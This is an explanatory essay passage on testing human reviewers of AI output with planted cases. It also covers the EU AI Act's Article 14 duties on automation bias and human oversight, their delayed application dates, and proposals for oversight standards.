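Small tests are a poor basis for ranking reviewers because their scores will differ by chance. Suppose 30 reviewers all have a true miss rate of 10%, and each sees 20 planted cases. About four of them will probably catch every case, and about four will miss four or more. A manager who rewarded the first group and disciplined the second would be treating equally accurate reviewers differently.

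Punishing misses also encourages reviewers to reject anything doubtful, which delays harmless work. If many reviewers miss the same case, the display or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness. Reviewers can get their own results privately, as screeners do after each planted image, while managers see the whole team's results. A reviewer who keeps missing cases over a much longer period may need training or different work, but establishing that takes a lot of data.

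### What the EU AI Act requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, "as appropriate and proportionate", and to override the system's output and stop the system safely. Article 14 does not mention attackers who exploit automation bias or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

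The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The article does not require them to use separate evidence, so one falsified image could mislead both.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's duty concerning automation bias shouldn't fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. The Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement should include measures against automation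 bias, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. A duty to raise awareness also leaves out measures that work in other ways. A lighter workload, for example, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

The duty is hard to enforce because one wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but an overseer could still reasonably judge the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts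 to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

Planted cases could solve part of this problem by providing many decisions with known answers. They would work much better for brain scans than for disputes about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could become the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will impose the cost on every high-risk system. Spain's AI supervisory agency already advises providers, in a non-binding guide, to include a "forced error mode" that tests the judgement of the people who will use the system (AESIA, 2025).

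#### When the duty applies

The duty in Article 14 does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and migration, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which probably include software that reads head scans, will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

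The EU changed the dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which moves the law slightly further from requiring results.

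#### Whether awareness is enough

Where a missed error could cause serious harm, reviewers need to be tested as well as taught about automation bias. A hospital could train every radiologist about the bias, keep perfect records of the training, and still not know whether they catch 90% of the AI's misses or 30%. Training did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice. Without a test, neither the hospital nor a regulator can tell whether the safeguard works.

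If the law required companies to test their reviewers and set a pass mark, companies would have a reason to plant easy cases. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may encourage overseers to reject AI advice too readily, and a test that counted only missed errors would add to that pressure. A better rule would require companies to report missed errors, correct advice wrongly rejected, the number of cases, the workload and how they chose the cases. It could apply only to decisions that have a clear right answer and are hard to undo.

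The standards could still include such a rule. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI, on quality management, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development. The standard on human oversight could require the provider to build the test mode and the deployer to run it with its own staff at its busiest times.
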